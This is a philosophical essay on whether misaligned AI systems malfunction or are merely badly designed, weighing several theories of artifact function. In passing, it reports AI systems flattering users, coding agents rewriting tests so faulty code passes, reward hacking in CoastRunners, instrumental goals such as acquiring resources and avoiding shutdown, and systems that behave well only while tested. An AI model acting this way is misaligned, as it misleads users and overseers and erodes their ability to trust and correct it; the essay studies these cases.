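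A general-purpose model seems to have some standard to meet. Plywood is not specifically for shelves or for boats, but a sheet whose layers come apart is bad plywood whatever you meant to build. Similarly, if a disk error scrambled some of the weights in one copy of a model, so that it produced only gibberish, we would call that copy defective without asking which product it was going into.

An AI system might have a very general function, such as producing text, but such a function would set a very low standard. A model whose function is just to produce text malfunctions when it produces gibberish or nothing, but not when it invents a refund rule. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025), who wants to know when two AI systems are the same, also finds very general functions too coarse to be useful. Ferrario sorts what AI systems do, at the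 most general level, into prediction, pattern recognition and generation. Software that estimates medical risks and software that picks military targets would then both be "predictors".

A better general function would be to give the kind of reply the request calls for. An AI system would then malfunction if it presented an invention as fact to somebody who wanted facts, but not if it invented things for somebody who wanted a story. However, what a request calls for depends on where somebody makes it. On an airline's website, "What do I get if you cancel my flight?" calls for the real rule, while in a game about running an airline it calls for something entertaining.

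This suggests that the model has a different function in each deployment. Ferrario treats a trained model as only one part of an AI system, and describes the system's function by what its designers intend it to predict, recognise or generate, and from what inputs. The standards for working correctly also vary with the setting. Doctors in intensive care may need an explanation of a system's prediction, but people who use a spam filter can do without one. Similarly, the same weights could have the function of supplying accurate rules in the airline's assistant and lively dialogue in the game. The same sentence about refunds could then be a malfunction on the website and a success in the game.

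Dividing deployments too finely brings back the problem with the doorstop. If each conversation were a separate deployment, the student's first question would make the airline's assistant a chemistry tutor. Scheele's two requirements suggest counting only uses that follow a settled pattern and for which somebody is answerable. A chatbot that a laboratory offers directly to the public could then have several functions, such as answering factual questions and drafting letters, without having one for every request. It would not be malfunctioning if it failed to give someone winning lottery numbers. Comforting the bereaved is a harder case, because some people turn to chatbots for comfort but there is little agreement about what they are entitled to expect.

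One flaw can also cause trouble in many deployments. A model that has learned to please people may promise an airline's customers refunds that don't exist and overpraise students' essays at a school. If functions belong to deployments, these are separate malfunctions, but they can have a common cause. It therefore seems best to judge most failures by the deployment, and to hold the model itself to a standard like the one we apply to plywood, which should not have defects that would spoil almost anything people reasonably make from it.

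### What the passenger was entitled to expect

If the airline's assistant has only system functions, it did not malfunction when it invented the refund rule. Someone explaining why the airline gets good ratings could say that the assistant's function is to please passengers, which it did here. Someone explaining how passengers learn their rights would find that the assistant contributed nothing in this conversation, but neither explanation implies that it failed to do something it was supposed to do.

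Shared practice leads to a different verdict. People go to an airline's website to find out which rules apply to them, and they act on the answers as they would on a desk clerk's. If the passenger books an expensive hotel because of the reply, she will complain to the airline, and few people would say she should have known better than to ask. By Scheele's test she was using the assistant properly, and it gave her a false rule, so it malfunctioned. A warning to check the reply would not make the false rule a success, since people check an answer in case it is wrong.

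On the social account, the stingier rule, which would have suited the airline but not the laboratory, would be as much a malfunction as the generous one. Passengers have never accepted these assistants as devices for persuading them to give up money, so the airline's private aim does not make that a proper use.

This would be true even if the airline had told the assistant to lie. If a butcher rigs his scales to read heavy, they do what he wants but fail to weigh accurately, which is what scales are for. "Crooked" describes them more naturally than "broken." On the social account, an artifact can fail at its function by doing exactly what its owner intends.

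## Does training or copying give an AI system a function of its own?

On the reproduction account, a butcher's scales have the function of weighing accurately, whatever the butcher wants from them, because people have kept making scales for the reason that they weigh accurately. An AI system also has a history of training, which made some replies more likely and others less likely, and of copying, as companies ran copies of it for their customers. If this history gives the system a function, it may be one that nobody at the laboratory had in mind.

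### Functions from ancestors

The account grew out of the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 proposal that, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump, so their function is to pump blood. As it stands, this definition counts too many effects as functions. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) repeats a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which gas leaks from a hose and poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function.

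Millikan and Neander therefore ask for a particular kind of history, in which things of a kind leave copies and some leave more than others. For the heart, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The ancestors of today's animals had hearts, which pumped blood and also made a noise.
2. Animals whose hearts pumped well tended to have more offspring, and the noise made no difference.
3. The offspring inherited hearts like their parents'.
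4. So today's hearts exist partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, and pumping blood is their function.

Unlike Cummins's account, this one lets a broken heart keep its function, because it has the same ancestors as before.

Preston applies the same reasoning to artifacts. Stone projectile points were probably for killing animals, and according to Artiga, people seem to have kept copying them because they killed animals. Copying artifacts is unlike breeding in some ways, since a plate does not make more plates. Artiga also thinks an artifact can have a function without having competed with other designs. The umbrella in his example would have the same function if it were the only model ever sold, because people would still have copied it for keeping off the rain.

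The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies objects that a history of selection cannot explain how malfunction is possible. Selection favoured hearts that could pump. If the function of pumping belongs to the kind of heart that selection favoured, then a heart that cannot pump is not of that kind, so it lacks the function and cannot malfunction by failing to pump.

The usual reply is that a thing belongs to a kind because of its descent, not its abilities. A defective heart is still a heart because it grew from genes inherited from animals with hearts. But descent alone may not seem enough to explain malfunction. Blind cave fish have eyes that descend from eyes that could see, and it would be odd to say that every fish in the cave has malfunctioning eyes. A defender can answer that a part loses its function when selection stops favouring what it did. Selection stopped favouring sight in the cave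 long ago, but it still favours hearts that pump.

Davies's objection has less force for a language model. When the airline's assistant invents a refund rule, the reply comes from the same weights that training produced, so there is no separate, defective item that we could exclude from the kind.

### Things without successful ancestors

New inventions are a problem for the reproduction account. Artiga thinks that Gideon Sundback's first zipper already had the function of fastening two edges of cloth, although it had no ancestors. If functions require a history of copying, the zipper got its function only once people had begun to copy it.

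Millikan's solution is to let one thing pass a function on to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has been before. The shade has no history, but the mechanism that produced it does, and its function is to match the animal to its surroundings. So the new brown has the "derived" proper function of hiding the chameleon. Millikan treats intentions the same way, because evolution has given them the function of getting people to produce things that serve their purposes. If you intend to make a can opener, the thing you make has the derived function of opening cans, even if it can't open any.

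For the translator that produced gibberish, this gives the same result as the intention account, but in more steps. Artiga objects that derived functions create needless duplicates. An umbrella would have the function of keeping off rain twice, once from earlier umbrellas and once from its maker's intention.

Preston's theory has no derived functions, so it implies that a failed prototype has no function. Phantom functions are more awkward for her. Her own examples include electric bug zappers, which are made to reduce mosquito numbers, although some evidence suggests that they do this poorly and may even increase them. According to Artiga, she finds it intuitive that such things have functions, but gives up that intuition because she thinks no theory can accommodate everything. The chatbot for contacting the dead would then lack that function, but if it kept selling because it comforted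 mourners, it could come to have the function of comforting them.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Some philosophers think a model can acquire functions during training, before anyone copies it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection. On their view, an arrangement of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the target.

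The usual method is gradient descent. At each step the algorithm runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, L. It then works out, for each weight w, whether a slightly larger w would raise or lower L, and moves w a little in the direction that lowers it:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

The last term is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The algorithm repeats this a very large number of times, with new examples.

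Natural selection works on many organisms at once, which differ from one another at random. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this randomness as the crucial difference from gradient descent, which changes weights in the direction of lower loss. The difference doesn't seem to matter much for function. If biologists found that mutations were less random than they had thought, hearts would still be for pumping, because their function depends on why they lasted and not on how they first arose.

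More importantly, gradient descent does not choose between competing sets of weights. A potter can make fifty pots and keep the best one, or press a single pot into shape, and gradient descent is like the second method. The new weights are there because a calculation showed that they would probably do better than the old ones, not because they have already done well.

Justin Garson's broader account of selection may help here. Garson thinks a thing can get a function without being copied if it outlasted others in its population because of what it did. In a developing brain, for example, some connections between nerve cells survive and others disappear, depending partly on their activity. Garson also requires that members of the population affect one another's chances of lasting. Otherwise hard rocks on a beach, which outlast the soft ones, would have the function of resisting the waves.

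It is debatable whether a network's weights are a population in this sense. They do affect one another, because once some have reduced an error, less error remains to change the rest. But training only raises or lowers their values, without removing any of them.

Learning from feedback fits Garson's account better. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a method in which a language model answers the same question several times and people rank the answers. The developer uses the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any answer. The reward model's scores then guide changes to the language model's weights. The answers are variants that differ partly by chance, and some ways of answering persist because they scored better than others.

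Training may be able to give an AI system a function without being a form of selection. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that learning from feedback is a second way for a thing to get a function. In both natural selection and learning, a feature becomes stable because of its effects. Natural selection makes a trait common in a population, while training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, but he adds that evolution or a designer has produced learning itself for a purpose, which gives us more confidence that it can set a standard. The leaking hose is different, because no process produced for a purpose keeps it leaking.

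The case that training gives AI systems functions of their own therefore seems fairly strong, whether or not we call training a form of selection. It is much harder to say which functions it gives them.

### Truth or approval?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that feedback can give a language model the function of stating truths. They distinguish its proximate function, predicting the next word or piece of a word, from its ultimate functions, the broader goals it achieves by doing so. Predicting the next word is a purely linguistic task, and Butlin argues in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) that language models cannot understand human languages because they perform only such tasks. Feedback seems to add a task that is not purely linguistic, because the people who rank the answers are told to favour honest ones, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

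Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model with this training fails at one of its functions whenever it states a falsehood, even if it does so frequently. Prey animals often mistake harmless things for predators, because a false alarm harms them less than a missed predator, but their alarm is still for detecting predators. If this is right, the model's history is enough to make the invented refund rule a malfunction, whatever anyone intended about refunds.

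But the people who rank answers can only reward what seems true to them. A frog snaps at small dark specks, and most of them are flies. We would naturally say that its visual system is for detecting flies, not specks, because only the flies fed the frogs. In feedback training, approval plays the part of food. An answer that won approval changed the weights even if it was false, and a true answer that people disliked did not get the same boost. Truth mattered only because people usually approved of it, just as specks mattered only because they were usually flies. When a reward model scores the answers, its score changes the weights even if no person would have liked the answer.

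This argument depends on raters in training having sometimes approved false answers or rejected true ones. Suppose the people who ranked the answers looked up every date and marked down every wrong one. Then no false date won approval, and the model's history gives us no reason to say that its function is to supply welcome dates instead of correct ones. So a model's function could be accuracy on subjects that people checked and approval on subjects that they did not, which probably include the refund rules of one particular airline.

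### When flattery is the trained function

If training selected for approval, the airline's assistant performed its trained function when it pleased the passenger. Its reply may be misaligned with the laboratory's intentions and the passenger's interests, but by this standard it is not a malfunction.

The same goes for the boat in CoastRunners, and Butlin would say that the agent had a goal as well as a function. He contrasts AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, with a system that learned to play Atari video games. AlexNet learned from the correct label for each image, and its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next. In a game, each move changes the next situation. The learning algorithm credits a reward to the earlier moves that made it possible, so the system learns to make moves for the sake of what they lead to. Butlin thinks this kind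 of learning gives a whole system a goal. On this view, the CoastRunners agent's goal was a high score, and it achieved that goal by looping.

If the assistant's trained function is to win approval, an honest reply can be a malfunction. Suppose it correctly tells another passenger that she is owed nothing, and she gives it one star. By the standard of its training, this reply failed. Someone who holds the reproduction account can accept this odd result, because a thing's history can give it a function that we don't want it to perform. The spikes on a virus, for example, have the function of getting it into cells, and we are glad when a drug stops them from working.

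On the reproduction account, two identical systems can have different functions. Butlin imagines a system that learned by reward and a network trained on labelled examples to copy its every move. He thinks only the first has goals, because only its learning was sensitive to the results of its moves. Two laboratories might also arrive at the same weights, one by rewarding approval and the other by rewarding checked answers. The same invented rule would then be a success for the first laboratory's model and a failure for the second's. This problem is not unique to the reproduction account, since people can also make identical objects with different intentions. But it supports the argument in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* that researchers who want to predict a system's failures should go by its present use.

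### Training, release and sale

A laboratory usually trains more than one version of a model, tests them and decides which to release. This is selection among variants, and it need not favour what training favoured. If the laboratory discards a charming version because it makes things up and releases a duller one that does so less often, the public has the duller version because it is more honest, even though both may have learned from human approval. A laboratory can also reverse its choice, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering update.

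Businesses then choose which model to build on, and the popular ones get more copies and more successors. This history most resembles that of plates and umbrellas. It can override the designers' intentions, as it did with Post-it notes. Artiga recounts that their inventor, Spencer Silver, was trying to make a very strong glue. People kept buying the notes because they peel off easily, so a note that does so is not failing.

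If airlines buy an assistant because it pleases passengers, pleasing passengers might become its function in the same way. But the delighted passenger was pleased with the refund rule only because she believed it. If passengers learned that the assistant made up rules, they would stop trusting it, and airlines would presumably stop buying it. So the sales depend on accurate answers, much as a forged banknote is worth something only because most banknotes are real. The argument works less well for a chatbot that people use for company. Its users may like compliments whether or not they are true, and flattery could be the whole reason it sells.

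The same assistant may have been trained on people's approval, released because it was fairly honest, and widely copied because it saved airlines money. If each of these histories gives it a function, a single reply can fulfil one function and fail at another. The reproduction account does not rank these functions. An airline might care most about the one that explains why there are so many copies, while a researcher trying to understand an odd reply will probably care more about the one that came from training.

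### Artiga's two conditions

Artiga combines the reproduction account with the intention account. He begins by listing what a theory of artifact function should achieve.

| Requirement | What the theory should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Essential and accidental | Separate functions from mere effects | A laptop fan cools, and its noise is only an effect |
| Normativity | Make functions set a standard | A fan that does not cool falls short |
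| Explanation | Help to explain why the artifact exists and has its structure | Laptops have fans because fans cool |
| Innovation | Allow the first of a kind to have a function | The first zipper |
| Phantom | Allow functions that nothing of the kind can perform | Amulets against the evil eye |
| Unification | Use one sense of "artifact function" | Umbrellas keep off rain in one sense, not two |
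| Relation | Draw no hard line between artifacts and living things | Roses, which people have bred for centuries |

He ranks unification below the others, as nice to have. Selection accounts have trouble explaining innovation and phantom functions, while intention accounts separate the functions of artifacts from those of living things. Intention accounts also leave out a function that a totem pole may have, strengthening a group's sense of identity without anyone intending it to.

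On Artiga's Dual-Aspect Theory, an effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if two conditions hold:

1. The artifact belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because things of that type had the effect.
2. Some agent with control over the artifact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for that effect.

For a hammer, driving nails meets both conditions. An effect that meets only one is still a function, but a marginal one. Amulets meet only the second condition, and totem poles, as devices for strengthening a group, meet only the first. An effect that meets neither, such as a rock's blocking the wind, is not a function.

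Artiga also requires control, because a man on his sofa can't give the Eiffel Tower the function of being a bird's nest just by deciding on it. But the control can be slight. Artiga thinks that if you know your neighbour is allergic to some wild plants in your garden and you leave them there on purpose, you have given them the function of annoying your neighbour.

This example has a close parallel in AI. Suppose a model flatters people because training rewarded flattery, and the company finds that this is one reason the model sells. If nobody intended the flattery, it is a marginal function, like the totem pole's. If the company then deliberately leaves the flattery in place because it brings customers back, somebody with control now intends the effect. On Artiga's theory, flattery has then become a paradigm function, even though the model's weights have not changed.

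The theory assigns functions too freely to be used for identifying malfunctions. Unlike ICE theory, it does not require a justified belief, so a laboratory that sincerely intended its chatbot to predict earthquakes would give it the marginal function of predicting them. Artiga considers adding such a requirement but decides against it, partly because of homeopathy. A common flu remedy contains one part of duck offal to 10^400 parts of water, and scientists who call it useless accept that it is for treating illness but say it cannot do so.

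Users also count as agents with control. The student who uses the airline's assistant for her chemistry homework gives it a marginal function as a tutor. Artiga sees an obvious sense in which an object malfunctions whenever it fails to do what someone intends to use it for, so the telephone that slips away from the door would be malfunctioning as a doorstop. It seems better to keep his distinction between paradigm and marginal functions and to say that an object malfunctions, without qualification, only when it fails at a paradigm function.

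### Two verdicts on the refund

If the assistant's function comes from its training history, it probably did not malfunction. Nobody is likely to have checked answers about this airline's refunds during training, so training more likely selected for approval than for accuracy, and the passenger approved of the answer.

Artiga's theory, by contrast, implies that the invented rule was a malfunction. The laboratory, which had control over the assistant, intended it to give honest answers, and airlines have gone on using such assistants partly because passengers can generally rely on what they say. Giving honest answers about an airline's rules therefore meets both of the theory's conditions. Pleasing passengers may meet both as well, since the airline wants contented customers, but nobody with control wanted to please them with promises of money that the airline did not owe. By inventing the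 rule, the assistant failed at one paradigm function and did not succeed at another in the way that anyone intended.

This verdict depends on facts about the market. Suppose the assistant were the first of its kind and had spread entirely because people enjoyed what it told them, true or not. It would then have been reproduced for its flattery, which its designers did not intend, and not for the honesty they did intend. Honesty and flattery would both be marginal functions, and Artiga's theory would give us no reason to judge the reply by one rather than the other.

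## Can software malfunction, or only be badly designed?

The airline's assistant can have malfunctioned only if software can malfunction. Floridi and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, it can't. A factory can make a bad copy of a well-designed screwdriver, but in their view a program that goes wrong has a fault in its design or in the machine that runs it.

### Failing at the job and doing harm on the side

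Floridi and colleagues say that a token dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of tokens of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car, but it is less reliable than other motors of its type because it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. Dysfunction depends on the token's capacity rather than the result on one occasion, since a perfectly good anti-aircraft missile can still miss.

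Because a token is compared with other tokens of its type, a bad design does not make its tokens dysfunctional. If all pens of a certain type write poorly on most paper, each pen does as well as can be expected of its type. Floridi and colleagues would be reluctant, though, to say that such a pen functions properly.

Floridi and colleagues say that the overheating camera misfunctions. They treat not burning anyone as a constraint on how the camera takes pictures, not as part of its function. Someone might object that a camera's function is to take pictures without burning anyone, so this camera is simply failing at its function. Floridi and colleagues reply that the function would then also have to include not smelling, smoking, making distracting noises or interfering with other appliances, and the list would never end.

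On their definition, a token misfunctions if three conditions hold:

1. Using it produces a particular side effect.
2. The side effect gives people a reason not to use it (an idea they adapt from the philosopher Maarten Franssen).
3. Normal tokens of the same type do not have that side effect.

A whole type can also misfunction. For this to happen, its tokens must typically have a side effect that gives people a reason not to use them, and it must be possible in principle for a comparable type to have the same function without the side effect. One example is a type of gas oven that cooked well but scorched the kitchen floor because its makers had not fitted an adequate heat shield. Ovens can be made that do not scorch floors, so the type misfunctioned.

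Petrol cars also produce exhaust, which nobody wants, but we don't say that they are malfunctioning because of it. A car with a horrible squeal is misfunctioning, and Floridi and colleagues think this is because cars can do without the squeal, whereas burning petrol always pollutes. The strength of the reason against using the car doesn't explain the difference, since the squeal may be a weak reason too.

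### The program that adds

They apply these definitions to software in three theses:

1. A software token cannot dysfunction, because no copy of a program is less reliable or effective than another, apart from differences in the hardware.
2. A software token cannot misfunction, because there is no normal copy that lacks the side effect.
3. A software type can misfunction, but only in comparison with another possible type that meets the same general specification.

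In 2008, a patch for the online game EVE Online used a file with the same name as one that Windows needed to start up, and thousands of computers would not start. Every copy of the patch had this fault, so no copy was misfunctioning by comparison with the others. "On Malfunctioning Software" illustrates type misfunction with an imagined version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever someone switches from English to a language such as Arabic and then indents the text. That version of Word misfunctions as a type if a comparable word processor can do the same job without restarting.

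Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies x by y, but mistakenly writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, the program returns 7 instead of 12. Floridi and colleagues say that, strictly, we should judge this program against x + y, which it computes correctly, so it does not malfunction. The mistake is a design error, and only the designer is responsible for it. If the programmer's code was right but the compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, translated it wrongly, the fault is in the compiler.

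Some programmers take a similar view. The blog Entropic Thoughts discusses the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software killed three patients in the 1980s. An operator who typed fast enough could set off a high-power beam. The blogger considers this an unwanted feature of the design rather than a random failure, because anyone could reproduce it. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues more generally that neither hardware problems nor programming errors are a distinctively computational kind of malfunction.

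It is hard to accept that the adding program does not malfunction. If we judge a program by whatever its code computes, every program passes, just as every system fulfils its purpose if its purpose is what it does. On the intention account, the program was for multiplying, and Floridi and colleagues say that an artifact functions correctly if it does what it was designed to do according to its specification. They do think that something is wrong with the program, so part of the disagreement is about whether to call a design error a malfunction.

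They also apply a looser standard to cameras than to programs. If every camera of a certain model failed to take pictures, they say, we could describe the model as dysfunctioning in comparison with the more general type "camera". By the same reasoning, we could say that the adding program dysfunctions in comparison with programs for multiplying. It isn't clear why software should be different.

### A fault in every copy

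We can apply Floridi and colleagues' definitions to trained AI models, though they do not discuss such models. All copies of a language model share the same weights, so no copy is worse than the others. If a disk error scrambled one copy, Floridi and colleagues would presumably blame the hardware. A tendency to flatter people or invent rules is in every copy, so it looks like a fault in the type, much like what product law calls a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect. In that case, the model misfunctions only if a comparable model without the tendency is possible in principle.

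Suppose an assistant answers questions accurately but also praises every plan its users mention, including a plan to stop taking their medicine. The model misfunctions as a type, because the praise is a side effect that gives people a reason not to use the assistant, and an equally useful assistant that praised fewer plans seems possible.

The invented refund rule fits this definition less well. The assistant gave it in place of an answer, so it wasn't a side effect of answering the passenger's question. That is a failure to do the job, which would count as a dysfunction, but Floridi and colleagues say software cannot dysfunction. They could call the invented rule a design error. Or we could make the same allowance as for cameras and say the model dysfunctions compared with assistants in general, which is closer to what people mean when they complain about it.

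If misalignment is a design error, it is hard to say where in the design the error lies. In the adding program, we can point to the plus sign. But a trained model depends on both a learning program and a dataset, as *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* (Nakajima, 2019) explains. The quality of a dataset is hard to define because the data are only samples, and nobody knows what the model will be like before it is trained. Nakajima proposes that faults in the learning program show up as measurable distortions in the trained model, and illustrates this with networks that read handwritten digits.

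But a model can learn to flatter people even if the learning program adjusts the weights as its programmers intended and the raters honestly report which replies they like. We can still call the choice to train on ratings a design error, but "design" then covers everything that shaped the weights, including the raters' tastes.

### Faults that nobody can avoid

Perhaps nobody can build a useful assistant that never flatters anyone. If so, the standard that Floridi and colleagues apply to cars would make flattery an unwelcome effect, like exhaust, and not a malfunction.

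Whether an assistant's flattery counts as a misfunction depends on what "avoidable" means. Under their definition of type misfunction, a comparable type without the side effect need only be possible in principle. But their explanation of avoidability also requires that the alternative be available without extraordinary effort and be comparably useful. A program that referred every passenger to the airline's staff would never invent a rule, but it would not be comparably useful. An assistant that never flatters and is as useful as today's is probably possible in principle, but it is not available if no laboratory knows how to make one. In that case, the flattery is probably a misfunction under the definition but not under the practical test.

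On the practical test, whether a model misfunctions can change without any change in the model. Floridi and colleagues expect this to happen with cars. As clean cars become widely available at similar prices, we may start to compare petrol cars with cars in general and count their exhaust as a misfunction. Similarly, one laboratory's model might start to misfunction when a rival releases an equally useful model that flatters people less. This is less strange than it sounds, since we often judge a design by what else its designers could have done.

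A fault doesn't become acceptable just because every product has it. Even if the world's only word processor kept restarting, we could compare it with a possible one that met the same general specification and did not restart. Likewise, if every laboratory trained its models on people's approval and every model flattered its users, that would not show that flattery was unavoidable.

Some errors may be unavoidable even when each one looks like a fault. According to *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), any difference between the actual and expected output of an ordinary program indicates a bug. A neural network that misclassifies an image need not contain a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. This is reasonable for a network that mistakes one blurry cat in a thousand for a dog. But if a network with the same overall accuracy misclassified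 every black cat, we would want to know what had gone wrong in training.

An unavoidable side effect can still be harmful, and the harm could be a good enough reason not to use the artifact at all. Car exhaust damages people's lungs whether or not we say that the car is malfunctioning.

### Does the designer control what the software does?

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the claim that all software failures without a hardware fault are design errors. They think the claim rests on two assumptions. The first, "complete control", is that software engineers fully determine a machine's behavior through the software they write. The second, "self-containedness", is that the software is a complete unit in itself. If both were true, any failure on sound hardware would trace back to the engineers, who would bear more extensive responsibilities than the makers of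 other artifacts.

They argue against complete control on the grounds that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. Floridi and colleagues could answer that a fault nobody could have found is still in the design. The adding program would still add rather than multiply if its plus sign were hidden in ten million lines of code. So this argument seems to bear more on whom to blame than on whether the fault is a design error.

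The argument against self-containedness is stronger. Many people take part in creating and running a piece of software, so its performance can vary without any hardware failure or design error. Suppose a banking app works well for years, until a phone maker changes how its phones save power and the app stops sending alerts on some of them. Some copies of the app are now worse than others, though the app's designers did nothing wrong and perhaps the phone maker didn't either. De Haas (2025) says in *Can't software malfunction?*, a short summary of the paper, that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it.

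Both assumptions fit trained models even less well than ordinary programs. An engineer who writes a program chooses each instruction, even if she can't foresee their combined effect. The engineers who train a model choose the data and the rewards, and the algorithm sets the weights. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes "unknown unknowns" that inevitably arise only once people put a model to its full range of real uses. Its researchers therefore use other models to search real conversations for signs that a reply didn't help, including cases in which the user hadn't noticed.

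A trained model is not self-contained either. The operator's instructions and the user's message determine much of its reply, whereas a power supply only has to be present.

### Copies that behave differently

Two copies of the same model can give different answers to the same question. A language model usually assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software that runs it picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. So one passenger may receive the real refund rule and another an invented one, even though the model and its instructions are the same.

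This alone does not make one copy worse than another. Suppose the chance of an invented rule is 1 in 1,000 and each of ten copies answers 1,000 questions about refunds. On average, each copy will invent one rule, but about four of the ten will probably invent none, while others invent two or three. The copies that invent more are no less reliable, just as a fair die that has rolled three sixes in a row is no more likely than any other to roll a six next. Random sampling therefore doesn't refute Floridi and colleagues. But it does mean that we can't always tell a design error from a random failure by trying to reproduce the problem, as we can with the Therac-25, because only the failure rate may be reproducible.

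Instructions are more of a problem for Floridi and colleagues. Suppose two airlines build assistants on the same model, and one forgets to include its refund rules in the instructions. Its assistant invents rules far more often than the other's. If the type is the model, both assistants are equally good tokens of it, and only their instructions differ. If the type is "airline assistant built on this model", one token is much less reliable than the other, which fits the definition of dysfunction. Floridi and colleagues accept that their definitions are relative to a level of abstraction, which is roughly how much detail we include when we describe a thing. But passengers deal with the assistant, not the bare model, so the more detailed description seems right for judging what happens to them.

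A defender could say that instructions are only input, and that giving a calculator different numbers doesn't make it worse than another calculator. This is convincing when an assistant answers a single question, but less so when it keeps notes on its customers from month to month. If mistakes build up in the notes and the assistant relies on them, it may give worse answers than a fresh copy would. Its weights would be unchanged, but it would have got worse with use, as a windscreen wiper does.

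### Goals that come with the job

There is another reason for denying that misaligned systems malfunction, and it concerns goals that nobody gave them. An instrumental goal is one that helps to achieve some further goal. Many AI researchers expect capable systems to try to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, thought that there was still little empirical evidence of this, but argued that such goals would be structural features of the systems that had them, not malfunctions. The argument goes roughly like this:

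1. An AI system is an artifact, so its ends come from the people who design, train and deploy it. A bed is likewise for sleeping on because of its makers and users, since wood has no tendency of its own to be slept on.
2. Once something has an end, certain means become necessary to it. A bed has to be stable and roughly flat. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity.
3. If training rewards long-term planning and the system works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary to its end, even if no designer thought of it.
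4. So a system that acquires resources for this reason is not malfunctioning.

Fourie adds that some unintended goals may arise by accident, when the training, the user's request and the surroundings combine in a way nobody foresaw. Aristotle's example of such an accident is a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that we can't eliminate instrumental goals the way we eliminate bugs, because "they are not bugs", and should manage them instead, perhaps by making systems plan over shorter periods.

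Step 4 does not follow from the others. A scorched floor also follows from the structure of an oven built without a heat shield, but the oven is still faulty. Fourie even accepts that an artifact can "malfunction relative to intention while still operating according to its actual structure". So if a laboratory wanted a system to do its work within a fixed budget and the system took more, it failed to do what the laboratory intended, however much the extra money helped it pursue the goal it acquired in training.

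"Necessary" also seems too strong for most cases. A bed has to hold a sleeper, but an assistant can answer questions about refunds without acquiring another computer, even if a second one would help. If planning over shorter periods removed the unwanted goal and left the system about as useful, the goal was avoidable, and the system had been misfunctioning by the standard that Floridi and colleagues apply to ovens. For a system that has to run a factory for a year, short-term planning might ruin the system, and the goal would be more like exhaust, an unavoidable by-product.

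By de Haas and Houkes's argument, nobody can reliably find every fault in a large program, but the faults that remain are still faults. Unwanted goals in an AI system could likewise be faults even if, as may well be true, nobody can eliminate them all.

### Disobedient or broken?

Broken machines usually lose abilities, whereas a misaligned system may be very good at what it does. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, discusses cases in which coding tools delete important files or rewrite a test so that faulty code passes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is capable of leaving files and tests alone, but in training it learned to make tests pass, which isn't always the same as writing the code the user wants. Fourie describes a related problem called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent but pursues a different goal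 from the one that training rewarded. Someone might therefore call such a system disobedient rather than broken, like a clever employee who ignores her manager.

The comparison with an employee leaves out the most important difference, which is that nobody made her for the job. That is why we don't say she is malfunctioning when she disobeys instructions. People did make the assistant to follow instructions, so if it disobeys them, it fails at something it is for. Similarly, a car that turns left when you steer right is broken, even if it turns smoothly.

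"Disobedient" also suggests that the system understood what people wanted and went against it, which is often doubtful. *When is misalignment just a bug*, a post by an engineer who has worked on testing chips and self-driving cars, imagines a medical system that is careful only when a doctor is watching. In training, the cases with a doctor present were also the more severe ones, so the system learned to respond to the doctor's presence instead of the severity of the illness. It treats severe cases badly when no doctor is there, but it isn't defying anyone. The engineer regards this as a gap in coverage, which the makers can close by testing severe cases without a doctor. The post on Thing of Things also allows that Claude Code may sincerely be trying to do what the user wants without understanding that people don't want their files deleted.

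The word "disobedient" fits better when a system has a hidden aim, recognises when people are testing it and behaves well until they stop. The engineer thinks this kind of strategic deception is not like a bug. You can usually find a bug by testing more situations, because it doesn't adapt to the tests. This is a good reason to look for deception in other ways, but it doesn't show that a deceptive system is working properly. If its makers intended it to be honest with them, it has failed at part of its function, however well it hides the failure, so it can be both disobedient and malfunctioning.

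### Seven collisions and one road

A system can malfunction without being misaligned. Imagine a navigation app that diverts drivers around collisions and is programmed to stop sending cars down a side road once it estimates that the road is full. One icy day there are seven collisions within half an hour on the road out of a ski resort. The best way around them is a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour. But the app counts the diverted cars separately for each collision, so it sends 400 vehicles an hour onto the county road for each one. The total is 2,800 an hour, seven times what the road can carry. The county road has no phone reception, so the app doesn't detect the traffic jam and keeps sending more cars. Two hours later it has diverted 5,000 vehicles, the jam is 14 miles long, and hundreds of people are spending the night in the snow.

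On the intention account, this is plainly a malfunction, because the makers wanted the app to get people home and keep them out of traffic jams. Floridi and colleagues would call it a design error, because every copy of the app counts the same way. The makers could have avoided the error by having the app add up the diversions from all the collisions.

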